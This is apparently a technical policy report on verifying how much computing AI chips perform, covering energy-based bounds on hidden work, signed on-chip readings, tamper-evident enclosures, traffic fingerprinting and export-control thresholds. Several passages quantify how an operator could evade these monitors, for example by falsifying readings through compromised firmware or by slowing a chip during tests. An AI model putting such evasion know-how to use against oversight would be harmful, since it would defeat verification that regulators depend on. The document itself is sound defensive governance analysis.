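s × u + k = g × (1 − u), so u = (g − k) ÷ (s + g)

Putting that value of u into either limit gives the largest possible amount of hidden work:

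H_max = g × (s + k) ÷ (s + g)

With the A100 values, this is 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2), or 1.16 machines. The table shows how the limits change with the amount of declared work.

| Declared work (u) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Hidden work that the verifier can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
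| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The meter is most useful for a chip that the operator declares idle. Without a meter, such a chip could have done two machines' worth of hidden work, and the energy reading lowers that limit to 0.26 machines' worth. Above 42% utilisation, the chip's capacity already limits hidden work more than the energy reading does, so the reading adds nothing. The worst case for a verifier is in the middle of the 20% to 60% range usual for training language models.

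### How the researchers measured the costs

Kimpson and colleagues used the A100's built-in energy counter. To find the range of declared costs, they multiplied matrices with 2,048 rows and columns in 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. For each property, they calculated how much the energy per operation changed when the other two stayed the same:

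- number format: a factor of 13.5;
- data: a factor of 1.88;
- memory arrangement: a factor of 1.04.

In one memory arrangement, the chip kept reusing a single pair of matrices that fit, or nearly fit, in its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. In the other, it rotated through eight pairs and had to keep fetching them from main memory. The choice of arrangement made little difference because matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. The researchers expect it to matter much more in programs that spend most of their time moving data.

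The three factors multiply to 26.5, close to the factor of 24.8 between the combinations that use the least and the most energy. The properties therefore act almost independently, and confirming one narrows the range by roughly that property's factor. Confirming the format helps most, because the range of declared energy use would otherwise be 17 times as wide.

The researchers measured the card's idle power in five states. The readings ranged from 62.9 watts before any program had started to 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. To allow for error in the counter, they lowered the bottom of the range by 5% and raised the top by 5%, which made the range 41.2 watts wide.

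The calculation has to use the marginal energy of a hidden operation, meaning the extra energy that one more operation uses, because the chip draws idle power whether or not any hidden work runs. To measure it, the researchers ran a fixed job within a 10-second window and added different amounts of other work. Total energy rose linearly, by 0.53 picojoules per 8-bit operation and 0.77 per 16-bit operation. The calculation uses the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76. Dividing total energy by total operations would have added 0.26 to 0.39 picojoules to these figures, overstating the energy that hidden work needs and making the limit on it look tighter than it is.

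The 1.16 figure assumes that the declared work and the hidden work each use as little power as they can while idle power is also at its minimum. A real chip may not be able to achieve all three at once, so the true ambiguity could be smaller. Based on measured runs, it is at least 0.41 machines.

Using the published peak speeds also loosens the limit. In the researchers' programs, 8-bit work reached 307.7 trillion operations per second, only 1.25 times the speed of 16-bit work. Using the measured speeds lowers the worst case to 0.91 machines, but a verifier can't rely on that figure because an operator might have more efficient software.

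### Re-running the declared work

A verifier could run the same work, with the same data, on its own chip and measure the energy. This would narrow the range of energy per operation that the operator could declare, because the operator could no longer claim that the work used more energy than it did. Some error would remain because the two chips aren't identical. The A100s that Kimpson and colleagues tested differed by 2–3%, or about 0.02 to 0.04 picojoules per operation. They assume an error of 0.05 picojoules in place of the original range of 1.09, which reduces s from 2.14 to 0.10 and the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34 machines.

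The result depends on how closely the verifier's hardware matches the operator's. The researchers use an error of 0.2 picojoules to represent chips from different vendors, and the worst case would then be about 0.54. They have not measured how large the error would be between chip generations or cooling systems.

To re-run the work, the verifier also needs to know the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise, the energy per operation is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the estimated effect of voltage. Suppose some declared work uses 2.19 picojoules per operation at the highest voltage and 1.46 at the lowest. If the verifier doesn't know which voltage the operator's chip used, the energy per operation is still uncertain by 0.73 picojoules, and the formula gives a worst case of 0.98 machines.

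Kimpson and colleagues likewise conclude that the worst case stays at about 1 if the verifier doesn't know the clock speed. Re-running the work then helps the verifier very little, since checking the number format had already lowered the worst case to 1.16. Kimpson writes in his later paper on supply current that the limit "tightens sharply" once a verifier can re-run the declared work, but this is true only if the verifier also knows the clock speed.

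### What a clock reading is worth

If the verifier can re-run the declared work, a trustworthy clock reading would reduce the worst case for hidden computing by about two-thirds, from 1 machine to 0.34. The verifier would know the clock speed, and therefore the voltage, and could run its own chip at the same setting.

A verifier who had only the average or median clock speed over a long period could choose the wrong voltage for the declared work. In the experiment that added work to a 10-second window, the median rose from 1,275 to 1,410 MHz as the chip spent less time idle, even though the minimum and maximum were the same in every window. The verifier would need to know the clock speed while the declared work was running.

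A voltage sensor on the chip could serve the same purpose. A sensor as precise as the delay monitors on IBM's POWER7 would leave an uncertainty of about 3.4% in the energy per operation, or 0.07 picojoules for an operation that uses 2.19. Adding the 0.05 picojoules for differences between chips gives a worst case of about 0.44 machines. Such a sensor would therefore provide most of the benefit of knowing the voltage exactly, if the verifier could trust its readings and correct them for temperature.

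Kimpson and colleagues find that none of the possible sources of a clock reading (signed readings, locked clocks or an antenna) is ready to deploy. Only the antenna would not rely on the operator's hardware and software. A circuit gives off radio waves at its clock frequency and multiples of it, and earlier research has measured magnetic signals from a GPU's power circuits. Nobody has yet shown how accurately an antenna could measure the clock speed of one chip in a busy data centre.

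The researchers also don't say how much a clock reading would help a verifier who can't re-run the work, because they couldn't measure energy at several fixed clock speeds.

### Assumptions about the hidden work

Re-running the declared work doesn't narrow the range of energy each hidden operation might use, because the verifier can't observe the hidden work. The lowest figure, 0.51 picojoules per operation, comes from multiplying zeros, which has no practical use. Useful hidden work would probably use more energy per operation, so the same amount of unexplained energy would allow fewer operations.

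Kimpson and colleagues estimated the energy needed for useful work by measuring a transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model. They took the block from Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, converted its main calculations to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. They tested two versions with different proportions of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Each additional operation used 2.54 picojoules in one version and 3.21 in the other. The lower confidence limit for the 2.54 figure was 2.53 picojoules. If all hidden work used at least that much energy per operation, the worst case would fall from 0.34 to 0.071 machines.

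That large improvement rests on only two versions of one block. The researchers say that other useful computations might use less energy. If the true minimum were 1 picojoule, the worst case would be about 0.18. To rely on the 0.071 figure, a verifier would need to measure many more kinds of AI work, including versions designed to use as little energy as possible.

The last assumption concerns idle power. The lowest reading came from a card on which no program had started, but a card working throughout the period can't be in that state. Excluding such readings narrows the range of idle power from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers the worst case to 0.059 machines. About 70% of what remains comes from idle power. If a trustworthy sensor measured idle power directly, only the 5% measurement error would remain, and the worst case would be 0.030 machines.

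Each row of the table below adds one assumption to those above it, except the third row, which replaces the second row's unknown clock speed with a known one.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Range of declared costs (picojoules) | Lowest hidden cost (picojoules) | Range of idle power (watts) | Worst case (machines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the declared work | 1.09 | 0.51 | 41.2 | 1.16 |
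| Re-runs the declared work, clock speed unknown | About 0.73 in the example | 0.51 | 41.2 | About 1 |
| Re-runs the declared work, clock speed known | 0.05 (assumed) | 0.51 | 41.2 | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the transformer blocks | 0.05 (assumed) | 2.53 | 41.2 | 0.071 |
| Card in use throughout | 0.05 (assumed) | 2.53 | 31.3 | 0.059 |

The researchers also argue that anyone secretly training a leading model would very likely use 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit integers aren't suitable for training one from scratch. If so, hidden work would have no speed advantage over declared 16-bit work, and each operation would use at least 0.76 picojoules. This lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66 with only a meter and a known declared format, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-running at a known clock speed. The argument is weaker for newer chips such as the H100, which can also train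 models with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

### How far the A100 figures apply

The formula works for any chip, but all the measurements used in it come from one GPU model. Newer chips would need new measurements, and the capacity limit could change too. For example, if a chip's fastest format were four times as fast as the declared one and everything else stayed the same, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to 1.56 machines.

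The 1.16 figure may also be too low for the A100 itself. The clock speed barely changed while the energy of declared operations was measured, so the measurements don't show how much less energy operations use at lower voltages, and the 1.16 doesn't include the estimated factor of 1.5 for voltage. As a rough check, if a lower voltage reduced the minimum energy per declared operation from 1.10 to 0.73 picojoules and the minimum per hidden operation from 0.51 to 0.34, the worst case would be about 1.49 machines. The published figure is therefore a reliable upper limit only for chips running near the clock speeds in the tests.

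The researchers took their readings from the chip's own energy counter. A verifier's meter on the power feed would add uncertainty, because it would also measure conversion losses and cooling. If this added 20 watts to the range of idle power, the worst case with re-running at a known clock speed would rise from 0.34 to 0.46.

More detailed power readings might tighten the limit. The calculation uses only total energy because, if the energy per operation can change freely from moment to moment, the pattern of power over time adds no information about the number of operations. Real chips are less flexible because their clocks and power supplies can change only so fast. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled these restrictions could learn more from the full power trace, but they have not worked out how much.

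The calculation also covers only a single chip. In a data centre, the operator can divide the declared work among many chips and number formats, and how the work is divided affects how much hidden work a shared meter could miss. Kimpson and colleagues leave a limit for a whole facility as an open problem. Their simulation of data-centre power doesn't provide one, because they use it to look for the rhythm of training, not to estimate how many operations ran.

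Separate meters for every chip would make hidden computing easier to rule out but would be harder to install. Baker and colleagues say that a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre's power, but the verifier would have to estimate and subtract the energy used by ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Measuring each AI chip precisely might require modifying the servers to put a sensor between the power supply and each of thousands of chips.

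## Protecting a measurement from the chip's operator

A trustworthy clock reading could greatly reduce the amount of hidden computing that a verifier can't rule out, but the reading must reach the verifier from the operator's chip unchanged. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could sign measurements of its own activity so that a verifier can check where they came from.

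Suppose a verifier wants the average clock speed of an A100 over one day. The chip counts its clock cycles and sends a signed total at the start and end of the day. If the total grows by 1.037 × 10¹⁴ in 86,400 seconds, the average clock speed was 1.20 GHz. The chip could have run at most 2.3 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations, compared with 2.7 × 10¹⁹ at its top speed.

A reading depends on a sensor, firmware, a signing key and a network. A power reading also depends on calibration data, and a chip that reports its own clock speed from moment to moment needs a reference clock.

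### From the sensor to the verifier

The sensor in this example is a counter. AI chips already have performance counters for memory accesses, arithmetic and data traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them. They propose *secure meters*, which nobody could reset except under agreed conditions.

A secure meter also has to keep its total when the power goes off. Flash memory can do this, but it is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total periodically, such as once an hour, and using a capacitor to power a final save if the supply fails. Without the capacitor, a power cut could erase up to an hour of counting, or 5.1 × 10¹² cycles at 1.41 GHz. Instead of using a capacitor, the chip could add an hour's worth of cycles every time it starts, but this would slightly overstate an honest operator's use.

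For chips that need a reference clock, O'Gara and colleagues suggest a protected real-time clock that corrects itself for temperature and pressure. If its sensors detected something abnormal, the chip could delete its keys. The verifier in the example doesn't need a protected clock on the chip, because it times the day with its own clock.

The verifier also has to trust the calibration data. Write-once memory, such as fuses, protects the factory's values but prevents anyone from correcting them as the chip ages. Rewritable memory allows corrections, provided the chip accepts only values signed by someone the verifier trusts. With either kind of memory, each signed report could include a hash of the calibration data for the verifier to compare with the factory's record.

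Firmware, the low-level code built into a device, turns the counts into a report. *Secure boot* makes a chip run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, and *rollback protection* makes it reject older versions. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that auditors may struggle to confirm that firmware on a proprietary chip does what the manufacturer claims. The verifier therefore has to trust the manufacturer to write firmware that reports the counts accurately and to protect the key that signs it. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring several parties to approve each update, for example any three of five.

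The chip signs its report with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. According to O'Gara and colleagues, it is safest for the chip to generate the private key itself, so that no copy exists elsewhere. A valid signature shows that the report came from a device with that key and that nobody changed it afterwards. The reading could still have been wrong when the chip signed it, so the path from the sensor to the signing circuit needs protection too.

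An old report still has a valid signature, so the operator could reuse it. To prevent this, the verifier can send a new random number with each request and require the chip to include that number in the report it signs.

The operator's network can delay or lose a report but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal to help detect tampering, so that inspectors can investigate any chip that stops sending it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden location if a measurement can't rule that out. A verifier enforcing a compute cap could similarly assume that a chip with missing reports ran at full speed throughout.

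Confidential-computing features on current chips provide some of these protections, but they don't cover well-resourced attackers with physical access.

### Seals, enclosures and inspections

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows signs of interference that an inspector can find later. A *tamper-responsive* one detects the interference and reacts, for example by erasing the chip's keys or permanently disabling the chip.

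Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough to verify how an operator has used its chips, because an operator that wants to avoid detection can't risk altering many of them. A guarantee about future use needs a tamper response, because a country that openly abandons an agreement no longer cares whether inspectors discover the tampering.

Random inspections are much better at exposing widespread tampering than a few altered chips. Suppose an operator has altered 100 of its 10,000 chips. An inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the operator altered only 10, the chance falls to about 26%. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every altered chip. If half of the alterations escape notice, the chance in the first case falls from 95% to 78%.

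Seals and cameras are the simplest options. Inspectors already use both to monitor nuclear material, and data centres typically have cameras. However, Petrie and Aarne report that some older seals were apparently breakable. A more elaborate option is a *physically unclonable function*, which derives a secret key from tiny, unrepeatable variations in an object. If that object is the chip's enclosure, opening it changes the variations and the chip can no longer recover its key. This works without a battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, so the enclosure may also need sensors that respond to tampering within milliseconds.

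Strong enclosures already exist for the small processors that store cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat across its wall.

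Repairs are another problem, because they can require opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If each chip had a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year, the chance of having to open an enclosure that year would rise from 5% for a single chip to 97.5% for a rack of 72. Spare chips inside the enclosure could reduce the need to open it, at extra cost.

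### A guarantee processor inside an enclosure

In a report commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie and Aarne combine these protections in a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. A small *guarantee processor* monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor can then certify, without revealing the operator's model or data, that the chip met a rule, and it signs the certificate. Its design would be open source so that each side could look for hidden functions.

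The guarantee processor could use several kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | What it could show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | The model's structure and the state of the work | Readings may pass through parts that the processor can't check |
| Instructions | The type of calculation | The AI chip has to carry them out faithfully |
| Network traffic | How chips share a job | Gives little information about work inside one chip |
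| Performance counters | Operations and memory use | Users can reset the counters on current chips |
| Power | The type of work, and whether other readings are plausible | The energy per operation varies |

Petrie and Aarne say that power readings are difficult to falsify without physical modifications. They mention an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the AI chip, but give no figures for its accuracy or its resistance to tampering. The prototype's existence is therefore not evidence that its readings would stay reliable if a dishonest operator tried to falsify them.

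For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne would put the guarantee processor on the only path by which data enters and leaves the AI chip, an arrangement they call an *interlock*. The processor could then control the traffic as well as record it. One way to build an interlock is to replace the network card, and a company other than the chip's vendor could make the replacement. An interlock might also have to encrypt the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, its fast connection to other GPUs, would take computing work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

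An interlock could count the operations behind a result even when many chips contributed. Suppose chip A runs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which runs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, counting its operations twice and giving 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data. The log of these counts would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in total. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes.

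The log prevents double counting but can't correct errors in the counts. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each interlock could get its chip's count from performance counters, instructions or power. A count based on power alone would be very uncertain, because energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25 in Kimpson and colleagues' A100 experiments.

### How ready the designs are

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but their estimates suggest that a version built into AI chips would take much longer. They expect changing the leading designs to take 1 to 4 years and the new chips to take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started in late 2026, both steps would be complete between about mid-2030 and late 2034. A version that engineers could add to existing chips might be ready in 2 to 4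 years if integration were easy.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. It rates coarse power monitoring and physical inspection as currently deployable. Facilities already meter their power. Inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

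On-chip metering and flexHEG both get the rating "requires R&D", which the paper defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. For on-chip metering, it cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. It compares three designs:

- many small security circuits spread across the chip;
- a single guarantee processor in an enclosure;
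- the performance counters that chips already have.

A published version of the first design uses 10,000 circuits of about 40,000 transistors each, or about 400 million in total. That is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says circuits this small would probably not have room for adequate defences. It recommends existing counters for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements.

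O'Gara and colleagues don't rate readiness on a scale, but they also conclude that the necessary parts need more work. Secure processors and memory exist, but engineers designed them for cases where the chip's owner isn't the attacker. Anti-tamper techniques haven't been tested extensively on fast, hot AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues favour designs that can be added to existing hardware, because a redesigned chip could take several years to reach production while the number of unprotected chips keeps growing.

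The two papers differ most on how much protection is enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for tamper evidence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach to nuclear material. It says alterations only have to be detectable, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state. It says interference during design or manufacturing is a more serious threat, because one change could affect every chip in a production run. O'Gara and colleagues accept that inspections, video and seals could help, but they doubt that inspections can be thorough enough and would prefer features that prevent tampering.

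The case for tamper evidence is stronger for readings of past clock speed or power, because the verifier only needs to know whether to believe them. But it depends on regular inspections, since nobody would see the evidence without them.

### Moving trust outside the chip

A verifier that uses its own meter doesn't need to trust the chip's firmware, keys or vendor. The meter still needs calibration, a signing key and protection from tampering, because it sits in the operator's building. But the verifier can choose the meter's parts, test it before installation and replace it later.

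*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre. A device on the data centre's external links hashes all the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The verifier can later choose some hashes at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work produces the same results.

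The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If the operator has misreported a fraction p of its records, the chance of finding at least one in k random checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records.

The operator and the verifier don't have to trust the same processor. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without computing, gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only the correct hashes leave the building. Where the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together so that neither can choose the result. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method sufficient to establish trust in a chip against a highly capable adversary, a problem their design avoids.

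The device also changes parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as optional values in the packet headers and the exact timing of packets. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the building. The device doesn't detect the work itself, because it doesn't monitor traffic between chips inside the data centre.

The design depends on physical monitoring of the whole site to ensure no other link exists. The operator also has to store all the recorded data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token sent to a customer carries about 200 bytes of extra data, so a service producing a million tokens per second would have to store about 17 terabytes of it per day. Checking the records also requires rerunning the declared work and getting matching results, a step the researchers leave to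 other work.

Recording traffic could make a power meter more useful by giving the verifier the data needed to re-run the declared work, though the recording itself gives no information about clock speed or power.

| Approach | Adding it to an existing data centre | What the verifier receives | Physical access | Dependence on the chip's vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed readings from the chip | Firmware update, or new chips if the sensors are inadequate | Selected totals | Tamper inspections | High |
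| FlexHEG on a network card | New cards and enclosures | Certificates | Tamper inspections | Moderate |
| External power meter | New sensors for each chip, or a few for the whole site | Power over time | Access to power cables, and checks on the meters | Low |
| Traffic recording | New devices on all outside links | Hashes, with the data checked in a secure facility | Monitoring of the whole site | Low |

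Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. That excludes the cost of equipping and monitoring a large data centre. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, and guess that operators might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, or about 5% if regulations required it.

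The designs that release only hashes or certificates are better for privacy. A fast power trace reveals more, because it can show what kind of work a chip is doing, as the experiment with a probe on the power cable demonstrated. Having the meter report only energy totals would reduce this exposure, but the verifier would then lose the information needed to recognise training.

Relying on equipment outside the chip reduces dependence on the vendor but requires more access to the operator's building. A country that would not trust a foreign chipmaker might also refuse to let foreign inspectors monitor its data centres.

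### Readings that constrain each other

A verifier can also compare readings that are related by physical laws. Petrie and Aarne argue that several independent sources are harder to falsify, because an operator would have to falsify them all consistently.

Voltage limits how fast a chip's clock can run. Suppose a chip can reach at most 1.41 GHz at 0.75 volts. By the gate-delay formula used earlier, it could reach only about 1.17 GHz at 0.65 volts, so a report of 1.41 GHz at 0.65 volts would mean that at least one reading was wrong. A safety margin would weaken this check. With a margin of 15%, the chip could reach 1.35 GHz at 0.65 volts.

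The voltage reading is less useful for detecting an understated clock speed, because a chip can run slowly at a high voltage. Under dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), each clock setting normally has its own voltage, so a voltage too high for the reported speed would be suspicious. But chips have a minimum supply voltage, and a range of slow clock speeds can share it, so the reading can't distinguish between those speeds.

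Power is better for detecting an understated clock speed. Suppose the most demanding program makes a chip draw 400 watts at 1.41 GHz and 0.75 volts, of which 60 watts is static power. If the chip reports 0.70 GHz and 0.65 volts, its switching power can be at most:

340 × (0.70 ÷ 1.41) × (0.65 ÷ 0.75)² ≈ 127 watts

Adding the static power gives 187 watts. If an external meter shows 300 watts, the reported clock speed or voltage is too low. A reading of 150 watts is consistent with the report, but also with a faster clock and a lighter program.

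Measuring power as well as time could help show which chip answered a timed challenge. Suppose an A100 has to multiply 100 pairs of the large matrices described earlier. By the ordinary method, that takes 7.0 × 10¹⁵ operations and at least 22.6 seconds. The lowest figure that Kimpson and colleagues allow for the energy of an additional 16-bit operation is 0.76 picojoules. At that rate, the work should use at least 5,300 joules on top of idle energy, or about 237 watts for 22.6 seconds. If the correct answer arrives on time but the chip's measured power barely rises, another chip must have done the work. A rise in power is weaker evidence, because it shows that the chip was busy but not what it was computing.

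A verifier who compares a chip's own power readings with an external meter has to allow for some difference between them. Huo (2026), in *Tooling More Tools*, compared the energy counters built into ordinary processors with a calibrated external sensor and found that the counters read too low, by an amount that depended on the processor's generation, its design and the instructions it ran. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* adds that even small unmeasured contributions, such as memory power, can accumulate and distort energy totals. If the verifier accepts a 5% difference over 30 days, the unexplained energy could run the chip for another 36 hours at its average power.

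Cross-checks fail when both readings depend on the same faulty or compromised part. Suppose an on-chip clock counter and an on-chip power meter use the same reference clock, and the reference runs 10% fast. Clock speed and power then both appear about 9% too low. The energy per clock cycle still looks right, so comparing the two readings wouldn't reveal the error. Altered firmware or a stolen signing key could also produce any number of false readings that agree with one another.

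| Pair of readings | What a contradiction would reveal | Shared part that could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip clock and voltage | A clock too fast for the voltage | Firmware or signing key |
| On-chip clock and on-chip power | Power too high for the reported clock | Reference clock, firmware or signing key |
| On-chip clock and external power | Power too high for the reported clock | Wrong figures for the chip model |
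| Timed challenge and external power | An answer from a different chip | A meter that the operator has altered |

Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of falsifying each of two readings without detection. If the chances are independent, the operator has a 1% chance of falsifying both. But if it also has a 5% chance of compromising firmware that handles both readings, the chance of falsifying both rises to about 6%. Adding more sensors behind the same firmware can't reduce that chance below 5%, whereas an external meter wouldn't depend on that firmware.

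## Which rules these measurements could serve

Even an unaltered reading is useful to a verifier only if it relates to something a rule limits. Existing and proposed rules cover how fast chips can run, how many operations go into training a model, what kind of work chips do, and whether they are running at all.

### Limits on chip performance

The US restricts exports of AI chips according to their *total processing performance* (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, defines it as:

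TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bit length

The first two terms multiplied together give the speed on the data sheet. For the A100's 16-bit arithmetic, TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit integers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so TPP is again 4,992. Multiplying by bit length makes it easier to compare operation counts across number formats.

The controls also use *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives these thresholds:

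| TPP | Performance density | Control category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if nobody designed or marketed them for data centres.

The A100's TPP is only 4% above the 4,800 limit. Lowering its top clock speed from 1,410 MHz to just under 1,356 MHz would bring it below the limit, and so would disabling 5 of its 108 processor blocks. But the chip has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density would then be about 5.8, which would put it in the third row of the table. An A100 would be exempt from the controls only if its TPP were below 2,400, which means a top clock speed of about 678 MHz, less than half the normal one.

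An operator can't change a chip's TPP by lowering its clock speed, because TPP is defined by the chip's highest theoretical speed, which is taken to be the highest speed the manufacturer claims. A lower clock speed would matter only if the manufacturer sold the chip as a slower product. Measured performance doesn't change a chip's TPP either, so the rating of an A100 is unaffected by the fastest 16-bit run by Kimpson and colleagues, which would correspond to a TPP of about 3,950.

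Suppose a manufacturer sold an A100 permanently capped at 1,355 MHz. After the sale, a timed challenge could expose a chip that ran faster than the cap, but the operator could slow the chip for the test. Signed cycle totals would show only the average clock speed. A chip that ran at 1,200 MHz for half the day and 1,410 MHz for the other half would average 1,305 MHz and appear to comply. The verifier would need either the highest clock speed measured over short intervals or proof that nobody could change the setting that enforces the cap.

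The size of the reduction also affects which measurements can verify it. A counter with a precision of 0.1% can easily distinguish 1,355 MHz from 1,410 MHz, but a power meter with an error of 5% can't. A cap at 678 MHz would be easier to check with a power meter, because a chip doing demanding work at twice that speed would draw far more power. Testing the silicon by raising the clock until errors appear wouldn't help in either case, because it would measure how fast the gates can run rather than the cap.

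### Independent testing before export

The US now requires independent performance tests for some exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China and Macau for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

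A laboratory headquartered in the US, with no financial stake in the deal, must review the chips before each shipment leaves the country. It must confirm that their TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and data rate to other chips are no higher than the exporter stated. It can test a sample of its own choosing. The exporter must also state the chip's peak power at maximum TPP, but the rule does not list power among the figures the laboratory must confirm.

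The rule doesn't specify how to test TPP, and a timed calculation alone would not be enough. If an H200 reached 80% of its peak, the laboratory would measure the equivalent of a TPP of about 12,700, but this wouldn't rule out a higher speed. The laboratory would also need to count the working processor blocks and find the highest clock speed that the chip's firmware allows. It is much better placed to do this than a later verifier, because it controls the chip, the clock and the power supply during the test.

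The rule requires no performance test after export. Its conditions for the buyer concern physical security and who may use the chips, including over the internet. Still, pre-export tests could make later checks more accurate. If the laboratory also recorded each chip's power draw and sensor readings at several clock speeds, a verifier would have a baseline from before the operator received the chip.

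### Limits built into the chip

In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined building limits into AI chips so that exporters could sell them under a licence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they noted that extra logic could enforce a maximum, set by the licence, for the H100's existing performance counters.

Such a limit would restrict a chip's total work instead of its speed. A licence for 4 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations, for example, would let an A100 run at its peak speed for about 15 days. The operator would then need a new licence, so the verifier wouldn't have to catch the chip exceeding a clock cap.

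Later proposals follow the same principle. In the design with 10,000 small circuits mentioned earlier, each circuit holds a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. In another, the chip stops when it reaches a fixed number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the existing counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a dishonest operator, because firmware can access them and their designers intended them for debugging.

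### Thresholds on training operations

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the US, a 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. A 2025 California law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

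The US order also covered computing clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast networking. This part would have been the easiest to verify because it concerned capacity rather than use. An inspector could have counted the chips. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers.

To enforce a training threshold, a verifier needs an upper bound on the operations used to train a particular model. Counting chips is enough for a small operator. A thousand A100s would need 371 days at their peak 16-bit speed to run 10²⁵ operations, so a company with no other chips could not have crossed a threshold of that size in six months. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would cross it in 29 days. An operator that large would have to show how it divided its operations among models, because clock counters and power meters don't record this.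 The verifier would then have to check the operator's records, for example by re-running some of the work.

A power meter could help show that the records are complete, but it still only loosely limits how much work could be hidden. For a single A100, the worst case was hidden work equal to that of 1.16 A100s with only a meter and a known number format, and 0.34 with re-running at a known clock speed. If those figures held for each of 10,000 A100s with its own meter, hidden work could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 32 days in the first case and 109 days in the second, so a verifier could not use this evidence to certify that the chips' operator stayed below the threshold for a year.

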